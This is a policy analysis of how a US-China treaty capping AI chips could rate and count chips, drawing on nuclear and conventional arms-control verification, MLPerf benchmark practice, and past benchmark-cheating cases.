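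To compare the methods, the two governments agreed at the Moscow summit in May 1988 to hold a Joint Verification Experiment. The United States set off an explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and the Soviet Union another near Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Both were planned to yield between 100 and 150 kilotons. At each site, teams from both countries measured the shock wave from a second hole about 11 metres from the bomb. Each country also recorded both explosions at five of its own seismic stations and told the other the yields of five of its earlier tests.

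Cables so close to a bomb might also have picked up electrical signals that revealed its design, so the teams fitted the cables with devices that blocked such signals.

Neither government published the yields. American press reports put the cable measurement of the Soviet explosion at about 115 kilotons, and independent seismologists got nearly the same figure from seismic waves alone. That supported the Soviet view that seismic methods could work well once analysts knew the right correction, but it did not persuade the United States to give up cable measurements. The verification protocol that the two presidents signed in June 1990 allowed both methods, with cable measurements for tests planned above 50 kilotons, and the treaty took effect that December.

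The experiment shows how one shared measurement can correct many estimates. If both sides accept that an explosion of magnitude 6.0 had a yield of 115 kilotons, they can solve the formula for *a* and use that value to estimate the yields of other tests in the same rock. But one explosion per site is a small sample, and each side had to trust the other's figures for the earlier tests.

The United States and China could hold a similar trial with one American chip and one Chinese chip before they negotiate any cap. If American analysts had estimated from photographs that a Huawei chip could perform 800 trillion operations per second, and the trial measured 720 trillion, they would have reason to lower their estimates for closely related chips by about 10 percent.

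### A joint test for a new chip

No treaty has set a rating by joint testing. The procedure below is a construction, and the table shows how much of it has a precedent:

| Step | What happens | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The owner's government declares the new type and its design data | START and the CFE Treaty |
| Sample | The visiting side picks individual chips at random | New START's random choice of missiles |
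| Workload | Both sides use programs they agreed on beforehand | None for equipment ratings |
| Tuning | Each side may write its own software for the chip | None |
| Measurement | Both teams time the same runs | The 1988 experiment |
| Record | Both teams sign a sheet with all the results | START's inspection reports |
| Provisional rating | The faster valid result counts at once | START's interim rule for new front sections |

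Notice should come about 30 days before the first data centre starts using the chip. The CFE Treaty required notice when equipment entered service, which would be too late for chips that can arrive by the tens of thousands within weeks. The owner would declare the chip's memory, its power limit and everything needed to calculate its peak speed. Until the test, the chip would count at the highest rating of any declared type.

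The visitors would then draw, say, 64 serial numbers from the chips at several data centres and seal those chips until the test. Suppose the speeds of individual chips are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 percent. The average speed of 64 randomly chosen chips will usually be within about 0.75 percent of the true average. If the owner could pick the slowest 64 out of 10,000, the average would be about 8 percent too low. On a fleet of 1 million chips, that would hide the equivalent of more than 80,000 chips.

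The basic workload could be the multiplication of two tables of numbers, each with n rows and n columns, which takes about 2n³ operations. With n = 16,384, this is 8.8 trillion. If a chip does 100,000 of these multiplications in 1,257 seconds, its speed is

8.8 trillion × 100,000 ÷ 1,257 ≈ 700 trillion operations per second

A run of 21 minutes is long enough for the chip to heat up and settle at a steady clock speed. The parties could add a test of memory speed and a short training run for a published language model on all 64 chips. They could borrow parts of these tests from industry benchmarks such as MLPerf, as long as they finalize the programs before they know which chips they will test.

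Tuning is the step most likely to cause arguments. An owner who wants a low rating has no reason to write fast software, so the visitors need the right to write their own, perhaps with 30 days of access to the chips and their programming manuals. If the owner's software reaches 560 trillion operations per second and the visitors' reaches 640 trillion, the chip's rating is 640 trillion.

The visitors have the opposite incentive. They could exaggerate the speed by using shorter numbers than the rules allow or by skipping part of the work, so the owner needs a way to check their answers. If the program outputs C as the product A × B, the owner can pick a random column of numbers x and compare A × (B × x) with C × x. For the tables above, this takes about 5,000 times less work than the multiplication. The two results will differ slightly because of rounding, so the parties would have to agree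 on a tolerance.

During the measured runs, each team should use its own clocks and power meters. Both teams would record every result on the same sheet, including any they disagree about. The provisional rating would become final after, say, a year, unless one side brought new evidence or appealed to the consultative commission.

### Trade secrets

A joint test would reveal little about a chip that anyone can buy, because a rival has probably examined it already. It would reveal more about an unreleased chip, or one that its maker keeps in its own data centres. To write fast software, engineers have to learn how a chip stores and moves data, and they can discover many of these details with short test programs, even without a manual.

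The host could reduce this risk by reading the visitors' source code before it runs and by keeping the computers disconnected from other networks. The visitors would take the results and their notes but leave the storage drives behind.

Makers would also care who the visitors were. START allowed each side to list up to 400 inspectors, and the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* explains that the other side could reject a proposed inspector only for specific reasons, such as a criminal conviction or a past expulsion. A chip maker would want to exclude anyone who works for a competitor, which could be difficult because many of the best people at tuning chips work for chip makers. The United States would also have to permit its own companies to take part, because its export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign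 engineer as an export, even inside the country.

An owner that found this unacceptable could be allowed to refuse the tuning step and accept the chip's calculated peak as its rating. If the peak in the example is 800 trillion, the chip would count for 25 percent more than the 640 trillion from the joint test. The maker could then decide whether protecting its secrets justified using that much more of its country's allowance.

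### Slow samples and hidden software

Random selection prevents the owner from picking slow chips, but the owner could still slow down the whole sample with special firmware. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University noticed the difference by measuring emissions during ordinary driving.

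Inspectors could do the same with chips by running the multiplication test at short notice on 20 chips at a working data centre. If those chips ran 10 percent faster than the original sample, the gap would be many times larger than chance could explain. Inspectors could also compare the digital fingerprint of the chips' firmware with the one from the original test.

This would catch a careless cheat, but an operator might be able to switch the firmware on every chip as soon as inspectors arrived. A chip that runs faster normally uses more power, so inspectors could also compare the site's power records from before and during the visit. However, a change in workload could also explain a difference.

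The party exhibiting a chip could program it to run slower during the joint benchmark. The 1988 teams did not face this problem to the same degree, because the Soviet Union could not make a shock wave slow down near an American cable. The safest response is to set a minimum rating based on the chip's calculated peak. If the minimum were 80 percent of that peak, deception could hide no more than a fifth of it. Inspectors would still have to physically examine a few chips to confirm the figures behind the peak, such as the number of arithmetic units.

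### Makers outside the treaty

A party may own chips made by a company in a country that has not joined the treaty. The treaty could not oblige that company to provide manuals or open its factory, but it could require the chips' owner to give notice, provide the sample and host the test, much as each CFE party supplied data for the foreign-made tanks in its army.

The visitors would probably measure a lower speed without the maker's help, so the floor would matter more. If the owner could not supply enough design data to calculate a floor, the chip would keep the highest existing rating. The maker might then cooperate, because customers would be reluctant to buy a chip that used more of their country's cap than its speed justified.

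If both parties own the same chip, either can test it at home without asking the other. This would make it hard to hide the speed of a widely sold chip like the H100. The Ascend 910C would be harder for the United States to test alone, because Americans own few of them and US guidance on Huawei's chips has given companies reason to avoid them. The United States would therefore depend much more on the joint test, and China could ask for something in return, such as the same access for testing chips that American companies do not sell to Chinese customers.

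## What industry benchmarks can and cannot supply

Negotiators who wanted a joint test for chips could use existing test programs. Since 2018, chip makers, server builders and cloud companies have compared very different hardware with MLPerf, a set of benchmarks now run by the non-profit consortium MLCommons. The companies run the same AI tasks on their own machines, inspect one another's entries and publish the results, usually in two rounds a year for training and two for inference. But all of them want their hardware to look fast, and China's main chip makers are largely absent.

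### The same task on different chips

MLPerf Training measures how long a system takes to train a model to a fixed level of quality. A company may use shorter number formats to go faster, but if the arithmetic is too crude, the model learns slowly or never reaches the target. TPP, which rates the B300 at its 4-bit speed, doesn't test whether a model can be trained well at that precision. MLPerf's tests for large models cover only a small part of a real training run, so a big cluster can finish one in a minute or two.

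MLPerf Inference measures how fast a system runs a trained model. In the "offline" scenario, the system gets all the work at once and can arrange it in any way. In the "server" scenario, requests arrive at random and the system has to answer within a time limit. StorageReview gives both results for one system of 288 Nvidia chips running DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. The system produced 2,494,310 tokens (word fragments) per second in the offline scenario and 1,555,110 in the server scenario, or about 8,660 and 5,400 per chip. A treaty that used this test would have to specify which of the two numbers counts.

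Entries fall into two divisions. In the closed division, every company trains the same model by the same method but can rewrite the code to suit its chip and adjust a few settings. The open division also allows new model designs and training methods, as Dell Technologies explains. A treaty would need the closed division's rules, because in the open division a new algorithm can give a mediocre chip a good score.

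### From code to published figure

AMD has entered its chips in the test for Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, and has published instructions for repeating its work. Every company uses the same training text and the same tokenizer, which splits the text into tokens. Users following AMD's guide to its 2025 entry download both from MLCommons' storage. Companies compete mostly on the software they use for training. For the language models in its June 2026 entry, AMD used its own training framework, Primus, with a library of routines written for AMD chips.

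The company then trains the model several times, because random starting values affect how soon it reaches the target. Dell Technologies lists 3 runs for the large language model in one version of the suite and 40 for a medical imaging task. MLPerf discards the fastest and slowest runs and averages the rest.

An automatic check then confirms that the submitted files meet the closed division's rules. A second automatic check compares how much training data the model and MLCommons' reference version needed, and flags any entry that needed suspiciously little.

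Next, the other entrants examine the code and logs. Under MLPerf's rules, a company that files an objection should discuss it with the entry's owner, and a review committee considers disputes. The entrants can vote by a two-thirds majority to exclude an entry they judge deceptive. If each of the 24 organisations in the June 2026 round had one vote, exclusion would take 16 votes.

An entry that passes review gets a public identification number. Number 6.1-0116, for example, identifies a November 2026 run in which 1,024 of Nvidia's Rubin chips completed the DeepSeek-V3 test in 4.14 minutes (NVIDIA, 2026). MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require anyone who quotes a result to give its identification number and division, and to label any figure that MLCommons has not verified.

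MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* warns that results are sometimes modified after publication. The inference rules also provide for audits, in which an independent auditor can get access to the machine under a confidentiality agreement. Jiang's *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* says the auditor may examine anything suspicious or interesting, even if it is not on the official list of checks.

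### Faster every round

When companies enter the same chip in successive rounds, the results show how much software alone improved its performance. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* gives the training figures below. The inference figures come from NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks*, IT-Online's *Intel delivers open, scalable AI performance* (2026) and Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Inference v6.1*.

| Hardware | Rounds compared | Gain in speed |
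|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300 systems, inference | September 2025 to April 2026 | up to 170% |
| Intel Arc Pro B60, inference | September 2025 to April 2026 | up to 18% |
| Intel systems, inference | April to September 2026 | up to 36% |
| AMD Instinct chips, training | June to November 2026 | about 20% |
| Nvidia chips, training | June to November 2026 | 20% to 85%, depending on the task |

The figures marked "up to" are best cases, and most tests improved less. The largest gain came on a chip whose first MLPerf results appeared only in September 2025, so a chip's earliest scores are probably the worst basis for a rating. Hardwareluxx also reports that AI coding agents now help tune the low-level programs used in training, which may make such gains quicker and cheaper for everyone.

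In June 2026, the best time for the DeepSeek-V3 task on 8,192 GB300 chips was 2.02 minutes, according to NVIDIA. By November, the same number of GB300s took 1.53 minutes, a 32 percent increase in speed per chip. The servers and networks may have differed, but the chips were the same model. A fixed type rating based on the June time would have been about a quarter too low by November.

### The size of the system

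Each published time is for a whole system, so a per-chip figure has to be calculated. The most direct measure is *chip-minutes*, the number of chips multiplied by the minutes they took. Fewer chip-minutes mean a faster chip. The table uses November's DeepSeek-V3 times from Hardwareluxx and from IT之家's *谷歌第七代自研 Ironwood TPU 交卷* ("Google's seventh-generation Ironwood TPU hands in its results"). Epoch AI lists Ironwood as the TPUv7.

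| Chip | Number of chips | Minutes | Chip-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300 | 256 | 31.96 | 8,182 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 1,024 | 8.03 | 8,223 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 8,192 | 1.53 | 12,534 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 10,240 | 1.38 | 14,131 |
| Google Ironwood | 2,048 | 5.03 | 10,301 |
| Google Ironwood | 4,096 | 2.62 | 10,732 |
| Google Ironwood | 8,192 | 1.70 | 13,926 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 256 | 16.12 | 4,127 |
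| Nvidia Rubin | 1,024 | 4.14 | 4,239 |

A GB300 did only 58 percent as much useful work per minute in the largest system as in the smallest, because chips in a large cluster spend more of their time exchanging data and waiting for one another. An owner that wanted a low rating could therefore submit its largest cluster and report everything truthfully. If the parties took the GB300's rating from the 10,240-chip run and Ironwood's from the 2,048-chip run, Ironwood would count for 37 percent more than the GB300. With 8,192 of each, the GB300 comes out 11 percent ahead. (TPP would put it almost 50 percent ahead.)

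Even the speed ratio between two closely related chips can depend on how many are used. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.0* reports June's DeepSeek-V3 training times for the GB300 and its predecessor, the GB200. The GB300 was 1.42 times as fast with 2,048 chips and 1.65 times as fast with 8,192.

Results are more consistent when different companies run the same number of the same chip. NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference* reports that AMD's partners came within 4 percent of AMD's own results. The cloud company CoreWeave took 17.65 minutes for DeepSeek-V3 on 256 Rubin chips, 9 percent longer than the 16.12 minutes of the faster entry in the table. So if the parties fixed the task, the number of chips and the software, they could probably agree on a rating to within 5 or 10 percent.

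### The choice of task

Nvidia compared its Rubin chip with the GB300 on all seven training tests of November 2026. Per chip, Rubin was twice as fast on DeepSeek-V3 and 1.4 times as fast on a recommendation model and a reinforcement learning task. The other four ratios were 1.5 or 1.6. A country with 100,000 Rubins would therefore hold the equivalent of 140,000 to 200,000 GB300s, depending on which test the treaty used. In September's inference round, Nvidia put Rubin's advantage at 2.5 to 3.7 times.

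The choice of task can even change which chip ranks first. On DeepSeek-V3, CoreWeave's 256 GB200s took about 12,200 chip-minutes, according to the company's own comparison with Rubin, while Google's Ironwood took 10,301 in a system eight times as large. But on the new reinforcement learning test, which uses the Chinese model Qwen3.5, 256 GB200s finished in 22.78 minutes (about 5,800 chip-minutes) and 640 Ironwoods in 18.02 minutes (about 11,500 chip-minutes). System size accounts for some of the gap, because adding chips speeds up this test much less than it speeds up DeepSeek-V3.

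Benchmark results can also differ from nameplate ratings. AMD's MI325X has a TPP 32 percent above that of Nvidia's H200, yet the two performed about equally on a popular test of fine-tuning (adapting a trained model) in 2025, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Nvidia’s Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark*. If the parties used TPP, each MI325X would count for 32 percent more than an H200 despite similar performance on that task.

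The parties could average results over several tasks. For Rubin against the GB300, the geometric mean of the seven training ratios (the seventh root of their product) is 1.56. But an average needs a result for every chip on every test, and these are often missing. For example, AMD submitted nothing for DeepSeek-V3 or Qwen3.5 in November. The parties would also have to choose how to weight the tasks, and a country that mainly ran recommendation systems would want different weights from one that mainly trained language models.

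The benchmark tasks also keep changing. In June 2025, MLCommons replaced a test based on GPT-3 with one based on Llama 3.1 405B, a newer and larger model (MLCommons, 2025). In the April 2026 inference round, five of the eleven data centre tests were new or updated (MLCommons, 2026). These changes keep the suite useful to buyers, but a chip that is no longer sold may never have a result on the current tests. Treaty parties would have to keep the old tasks in use for several years or pay to have old chips retested.

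### Who enters, and who does not

ServerNews' *NVIDIA стала лидером во всех тестах MLPerf Training 6.0* ("Nvidia leads every MLPerf Training 6.0 test") lists all 24 organisations in the June 2026 training round. They include AMD, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft's Azure, Dell, Fujitsu and several Taiwanese server makers. Together they entered 95 systems with 13 kinds of accelerator. The list includes no Chinese accelerator makers, such as Huawei or Cambricon.

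Chinese chips have appeared in MLPerf before. Alibaba entered its Hanguang 800 in the first inference round, in 2019, and claimed the best single-chip result on image recognition. A research institute in Shenzhen entered Huawei's Ascend 910, the ancestor of the 910C, in the training round of July 2020. In 2022 the Shanghai start-up Biren entered its BR104 and reported beating Nvidia's A100 on image and language tasks. A year later, the United States put Biren on its list of companies that need a licence to receive American technology. Chinese makers may have concluded that a high public score mainly attracts the attention of American officials. The Ascend 910C does not seem to have an MLPerf result.

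American companies are selective about what they submit too. Google did not enter Ironwood in the April 2026 inference round, or any TPU in the round before, according to taekim's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*. Under a treaty, a chip with no result could keep the default rating for undeclared chips. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* found the April results only partly comparable, because Nvidia, AMD and Intel used different configurations, models and scenarios.

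The companies that enter the benchmark also write much of the test. Engineers from AMD and Dell co-chaired the group responsible for the inference suite, and MLCommons' *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* credits an Nvidia engineer and one from the British company Krai with creating the text-to-video test. This works reasonably well when all the competitors have a say. China would be unlikely to accept the arrangement while its own chipmakers were outside the group, particularly since 80 percent of November's entries in the closed division ran on Nvidia hardware.

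### AISBench and IEEE 2937

China has its own benchmark, AISBench, which grew out of work at the China Electronics Standardization Institute, a body under the industry ministry. The institute also had a leading role among the Chinese organisations that did much of the work on IEEE 2937, a 2022 standard for measuring AI server performance. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a US-based international professional association, published the standard.

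The standard sets out how to test single servers, clusters and larger AI computing installations in training and inference. It specifies what to measure, such as time, throughput and energy use, and what the testing software must do, but it does not rate any chip.

AISBench supplies software for such tests. Engineers use its current tools on Huawei's Ascend chips to check how accurate a language model's answers are and how quickly the chip produces them. But there seem to be no public AISBench results, open to challenge by competitors, that compare Ascend and Nvidia chips on the same tasks. Negotiators therefore cannot yet use AISBench to determine how many 910Cs equal an H100.

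IEEE 2937 might still help start a negotiation. Chinese experts helped write it and a US-based body published it, so neither government would be adopting the other's national rules. The parties could take definitions and measurement methods from the standard and add tasks from MLPerf, several of which already use Chinese models.

### Scores that are too high

People have cheated on computer benchmarks for as long as buyers have paid attention to them. An early set of processor tests from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), an industry group, included a program called matrix300. Compiler writers found a way to rearrange the program's calculations that made some computers score many times higher, and SPEC dropped it from the 1992 suite.

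In a larger case in early 2024, SPEC ruled that Intel's compiler, the software that turns source code into instructions for the processor, used advance knowledge of one test program and its data to make that program run faster. This technique was of little use for other software. SPEC marked more than 2,600 published results as non-compliant, mostly for servers with Intel's Xeon processors. The results are still on SPEC's website with a notice attached, so the usual description, "withdrawal", is slightly wrong.

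In a simpler case, the testing company UL removed four Huawei and Honor phone models from its rankings in 2018 because they detected its graphics test by name and switched to a faster mode. UL discovered this by running a private copy of the test under a different name. The phones scored up to 47 percent higher on the public version.

MLPerf's safeguards target the same kind of fault. The inference suite includes tests to catch a system that stores and reuses answers, or that gives up accuracy when only its speed is being recorded. Competitors also have a strong incentive to look for prohibited shortcuts in a rival's code, and they know where to look.

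### Scores that are too low

Under a treaty cap, makers would want their chips to look slow, and most of MLPerf's checks would not catch deliberate slowness. The training check, for example, only sets a minimum for how much data a model needs to reach the target. A company could deliberately choose poor settings that require twice as much data, take about twice as long, and still pass. A chip could also detect the benchmark and slow down, just as easily as phones have detected benchmarks and sped up.

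The two sides in peer review would still have opposed interests, since each country would want the other's chips to count for more. The reviewer's job would be much harder, though. A reviewer can often show that an entry is too fast by pointing to the line of code that breaks a rule, but showing that an entry is too slow requires writing a faster program, which takes time, skill and access to the chip.

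Slow code is also weak evidence of bad faith. Nvidia's engineers were trying to win in June 2026 and still found gains of 20 to 85 percent by November. If Huawei's software reached only 60 percent of the speed that American engineers later achieved, Huawei could plausibly say it had not finished tuning.

The voting rule would also fail with only two parties. A two-thirds majority would require both votes, so neither party could exclude a misleading entry without the other's consent.

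For now, makers that enter industry benchmarks want high scores, so results from before a treaty are fairly good evidence of the least a chip can do, which makers would later want to hide. If a cap became likely, some makers would probably stop publishing. Governments that might one day want ratings therefore have a reason to save the code, logs and results now, and to persuade Chinese makers to enter while a good score still helps their sales.

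### Parts a treaty could use

Much of the procedure would still be worth copying, with changes:

| MLPerf practice | Change needed under a cap |
|---|---|
| Reference code and quality targets | Both governments approve each version and keep it for a fixed number of years |
| A free choice of system size | One agreed number of chips for every type, such as 256 |
| Several runs, without the fastest and slowest | The other party picks the chips |
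| A minimum for the training data used | A maximum as well |
| Public code and identification numbers | The other party can rerun any entry on the same chips |
| Audits with access to the machine | The auditor tries to make the chip faster, and uses a disguised version of the test |
| Corrections after publication | Both parties have to agree to any reduction in a rating |

Disclosure of the number format is also useful. Hardwareluxx reports that the June 2026 results were the first to list each entry's precision, and that future rounds will require this. The change came as more companies began to train with 4-bit numbers. AMD presented its June entry as a sign that the MI355X's 4-bit hardware was ready for production training. If results on several tasks confirmed this for other chips, the B300's high TPP would be easier to defend. If they showed that most companies still trained at 8 bits,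 the parties could base the rating on 8-bit speed instead.

Under a cap, a benchmark result is much better for proving a rating too low than for proving it right. Suppose China declares that a chip's peak is 700 trillion operations per second, and a customer's valid run averages 720 trillion. The declaration must be too low, whatever the customer's motive for publishing. A run at 300 trillion would prove only that the chip can do at least that much.

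## Declaring holdings by type and location

Even with a rating for each chip model, the parties need to know how many of each model a country has. At first only the owners know, so a treaty has to make each party declare its numbers in enough detail for the other side to check them. A national total of 60,000 H100s is hard to check, but an inspector can check that 8,000 of them are in a particular building.

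### START's data base

The two sides exchanged the first version of START's data base before they signed the treaty, with figures for 1 September 1990. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*, it covered the number, type and location of each side's missiles, launchers and bombers, and the technical characteristics of the missiles. The U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty Notification Protocol* sets the deadlines for keeping it current:

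| Event | Deadline for notice |
|---|---|
| Full update of all data | 30 days after the end of each six-month period |
| Change in the number of items at a site | 5 days after the change |
| Move of a spare missile between sites | 48 hours after the move |
| Start of digging for a new silo | 5 days after digging begins |
| New missile factory | 90 days before the first missile leaves |
| Planned totals for the end of the year | 1 February |

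A side could move a spare missile without asking permission, as long as it reported the move promptly. The notice listed the type, both sites, the dates and the means of transport. For missiles that went on mobile launchers, it also listed each missile's unique identifier. Without identifiers, a side could have shown inspectors the same missile at two bases and kept another hidden. Chips are far easier to move than missiles, so serial numbers would matter even more in a chip treaty.

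Inspectors visited sites to compare what was there with the latest declared numbers and types. Under the U.S. Department of State's *Annex J to the MOU*, each side also supplied a diagram showing the boundaries of every site open to these inspections. Either side could publish the 1990 figures, but the coordinates and diagrams stayed confidential unless both agreed to release them. Chip owners would probably want the same protection, since a list of sites with chip counts would help competitors and saboteurs.

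### Britain's 270 tanks

Under the CFE Treaty, each country sent its figures to all the others by 15 December each year, describing its holdings as of the following 1 January (British Ministry of Defence, 2017). The *Protocol on Notification and Exchange of Information* (Federation of American Scientists) required each country to give its national totals by type and the name and peacetime location of each unit that held equipment limited by the treaty. The standard charts are in the *Annex on the Format for the Exchange of Information* (Federation of American Scientists).

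Britain published its national totals. The tank entry in the Ministry of Defence's *Vehicle & Aircraft Holdings* (2014) reads:

| Tank | 1 January 2013 | 1 January 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Challenger 2 | 288 | 255 |
| Chieftain | 4 | 4 |
| Centurion | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 296 | 270 |

Britain's ceiling was 1,015 tanks. The Chieftains and Centurions were obsolete, and the army kept them as training aids, museum pieces or monuments at barracks gates. They stood on declared sites, and each counted the same as a working Challenger 2.

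Britain's Joint Arms Control Implementation Group collected the numbers through a census that asked every military unit what it held. The chain of command and the group then checked for errors, but some data were still unreliable. The published number of Sultan command vehicles fell from 187 in 2007 to 76 in 2008, then rose to 167 in 2009. The 2008 figure left out the army in mainland Britain because a new tracking system had produced inaccurate numbers. A cloud company with chips in dozens of buildings could easily have the same trouble keeping an accurate count, so a chip treaty should let owners correct honest mistakes without treating each one as a violation.

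Foreign inspectors could check the figures site by site. In the treaty's later years, a country had to accept a number of inspections each year equal to 15 percent of its "objects of verification", roughly the units and depots that held treaty equipment. A team of up to nine inspectors gave at least 36 hours' notice of its arrival but named the site only once it was in the country. The hosts told the team how many items of each type were present and had to explain any difference from the yearly declaration, such as why a regiment that had declared 50 tanks had only 44 on site. The inspectors then walked around the site and counted the items themselves.

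### When the data stopped

Russia suspended its participation in the CFE Treaty on 12 December 2007, three days before its next figures were due. Britain's Ministry of Defence reports that Russia stopped sending the yearly declaration but supplied summary figures in December 2010 "as a sign of goodwill". These listed 3,660 tanks at the start of 2011, against a ceiling of 6,350. The ministry's 2017 report still had no newer Russian data. The United States and its NATO allies stopped sending their own figures to Russia in late 2011.

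The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017) explains that the United States and Russia had 45 days to declare their forces after the treaty took effect, then updated the data every six months. They paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them, but kept exchanging data for almost three more years. In January 2023 the State Department told Congress that Russia had probably been under the warhead limit at the end of 2022, but might have exceeded it by a small number earlier that year. Because Russia had been close to the limit, even a small uncertainty in its warhead count made its compliance harder to judge.

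After Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, the United States responded in kind. It withheld its twice-yearly update, notices about the status and location of its forces, and missile test data, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's page on the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*.

Data on missiles remain useful for a while because countries build and retire missiles slowly, but chip data would go out of date much faster. If a country's holdings grew 2.6-fold in a year, as the world's AI computing power recently did by Epoch AI's count, a year-old declaration would cover only 38 percent of its holdings. A cap would slow this growth only if both sides still obeyed it.

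### When a chip starts to count

START applied to a missile once it first left its factory, according to the treaty text from the U.S. Department of State. The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* kept this rule. If a side stored a type of missile in separate stages, the first stage alone counted as a missile, so that side could not hide missiles by taking them apart.

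Under START, a missile's warheads counted toward the limit of 6,000 only once the missile was deployed, and the treaty treated a missile as deployed when its launcher counted as loaded. Each launch tube on a submarine counted as loaded from the day the submarine first entered the water. A silo counted as loaded when builders had finished the digging and concrete work, or 12 months after digging began if that came sooner. Satellites can detect these events, but usually not a crew lowering a missile into a tube.

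A chip treaty could start the count at any of four points:

| Moment | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The wafer leaves the foundry | Very few foundries to watch | Nobody yet knows how many chips will work, or as which model |
| The packaged chip leaves the packaging plant | The model and memory are final, and there are still few plants | The chip may be in a third country, without a buyer |
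| The server leaves the assembler | Servers are easier to count than loose chips | There are many more assemblers |
| The owner installs the server | Owner and location are clear | Chips in crates do not count |

A standard wafer has room for roughly 60 H100 processors. Some will fail, and Nvidia can sell the others as H100 modules, slower H100 cards or H200s, so a treaty cannot rate them while they are still on the wafer. If the treaty counted chips only after installation, a country could fill warehouses with uncounted chips and install them all within weeks of leaving the treaty.

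The packaging plant is probably the best choice, because chips leaving it have passed their final tests and can carry permanent serial numbers. START also offers a precedent for monitoring what leaves a plant. American inspectors were stationed for years outside the Soviet, later Russian, missile factory at Votkinsk to check what came out.

The declaration would need a separate, unrated line for processor dies not yet packaged into accelerators. Huawei reportedly obtained more than 2 million Ascend dies from TSMC through other companies. Each Ascend 910C uses two dies, so that is enough for a million chips, although Huawei would also need memory for them.

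The parties would also have to decide whose total a chip belongs to. START largely avoided this question by forbidding each side to base its missiles and bombers abroad. The CFE Treaty counted a country's equipment only inside the treaty's area, so British tanks in Germany counted but those in Afghanistan did not. The Ministry of Defence warned that its figures were therefore no longer a good guide to Britain's total equipment. A chip treaty with a similar boundary would encourage companies to build data centres outside it. It would be safer to count each chip toward the country where its owner's ultimate parent company has its headquarters, wherever the chip is. Unsold chips could count toward their maker's country.

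### A sample declaration

Suppose a country has a cap of 1,582,400,000 TPP, the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, and the parties use TPP as the rating. Its declaration might look like this:

| Site | Model | Count | Rating (TPP) | Subtotal (TPP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North data centre | H100 SXM | 40,000 | 15,824 | 632,960,000 |
| North data centre | B300 | 6,000 | 54,000 | 324,000,000 |
| South data centre | Ascend 910C | 20,000 | 12,800 | 256,000,000 |
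| South data centre | A100 | 12,000 | 4,992 | 59,904,000 |
| Port warehouse | H100 SXM | 2,500 | 15,824 | 39,560,000 |
| In transit to North | B300 | 1,000 | 54,000 | 54,000,000 |
| Total | | 81,500 | | 1,366,424,000 |

The country has 215,976,000 TPP left, enough for 3,999 more B300s or 13,648 more H100s. The chips in the warehouse and in transit count in full because they have left the packaging plant. The full declaration, which only the other party would see, would also list every serial number and each installed chip's building and rack.

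The declaration could be wrong in several ways:

| Fault | TPP left out | True total |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 of the H100s at North are really B300s | 229,056,000 | 1,595,480,000 |
| After an inspection, the owner replaces 500 boards of eight H100s with boards of eight undeclared B300s | 152,704,000 | 1,519,128,000 |
| 15,000 more H100s are in two undeclared buildings | 237,360,000 | 1,603,784,000 |

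The first and third faults would put the country over its cap. The board swap would use up most of the remaining room under the cap without anyone knowing.

### Checking that a chip is what the label says

An inspector could pick serial numbers at random from the declaration, go to the racks and have the servers report each chip's model and serial number. An owner could alter the software to give false answers, but recent Nvidia data centre chips, including the H100, offer a stronger check. Each contains a unique secret key. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the inspector checks the signature against Nvidia's certificate for that chip. This works as long as nobody has copied the key. It also requires inspectors to trust the chip's maker. Chinese inspectors would be relying on Nvidia's certificates, and American inspectors would be relying on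 Huawei's if its chips used a similar system.

Inspectors should therefore examine some chips physically as well. They could remove a few modules and compare the package size and number of dies with those of the sample from the chip's exhibition. An H100 and an H200 look much alike, but inspectors could tell them apart by running a program that fills the memory, which will stop at 80 gigabytes on an H100 and 141 on an H200.

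Inspectors would also need to check in both directions, as auditors do when they count warehouse inventory. They would pick chips from the list and look for them on the floor, which catches listed chips that do not exist or are the wrong model. They would also pick chips on the floor and look for them on the list, which catches chips the owner never declared.

Board swaps are hardest to catch if the owner has time to reverse them. Under START, the host had to stop moving items out of a site soon after inspectors named it for inspection, and a chip treaty could include the same rule. Surprise visits would help too, since the owner would not know when to put the original boards back. A B300 can draw about twice as much power as an H100, so an owner that replaced many H100s with B300s would probably need more power and cooling, which inspectors could look for.

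### Chips that nobody declared

None of these checks would find a hidden building. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimated how large a site has to be before others are likely to notice it. Satellites can reliably find a site that draws more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, because it needs unusually large cooling equipment. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like that of a hotel or hospital, and a site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

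The two undeclared buildings in the example would have 7,500 H100s each, so satellites could miss both. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis of satellite images, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But the figure is for sites that the owner is not trying to hide, and they think that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could go unnoticed if the owner hid it.

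Sales records can narrow the gap. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work could trace many of the rest but would still leave about a million unaccounted for. If those were all H100s, they would total 15.8 billion TPP, ten times the cap in the example.

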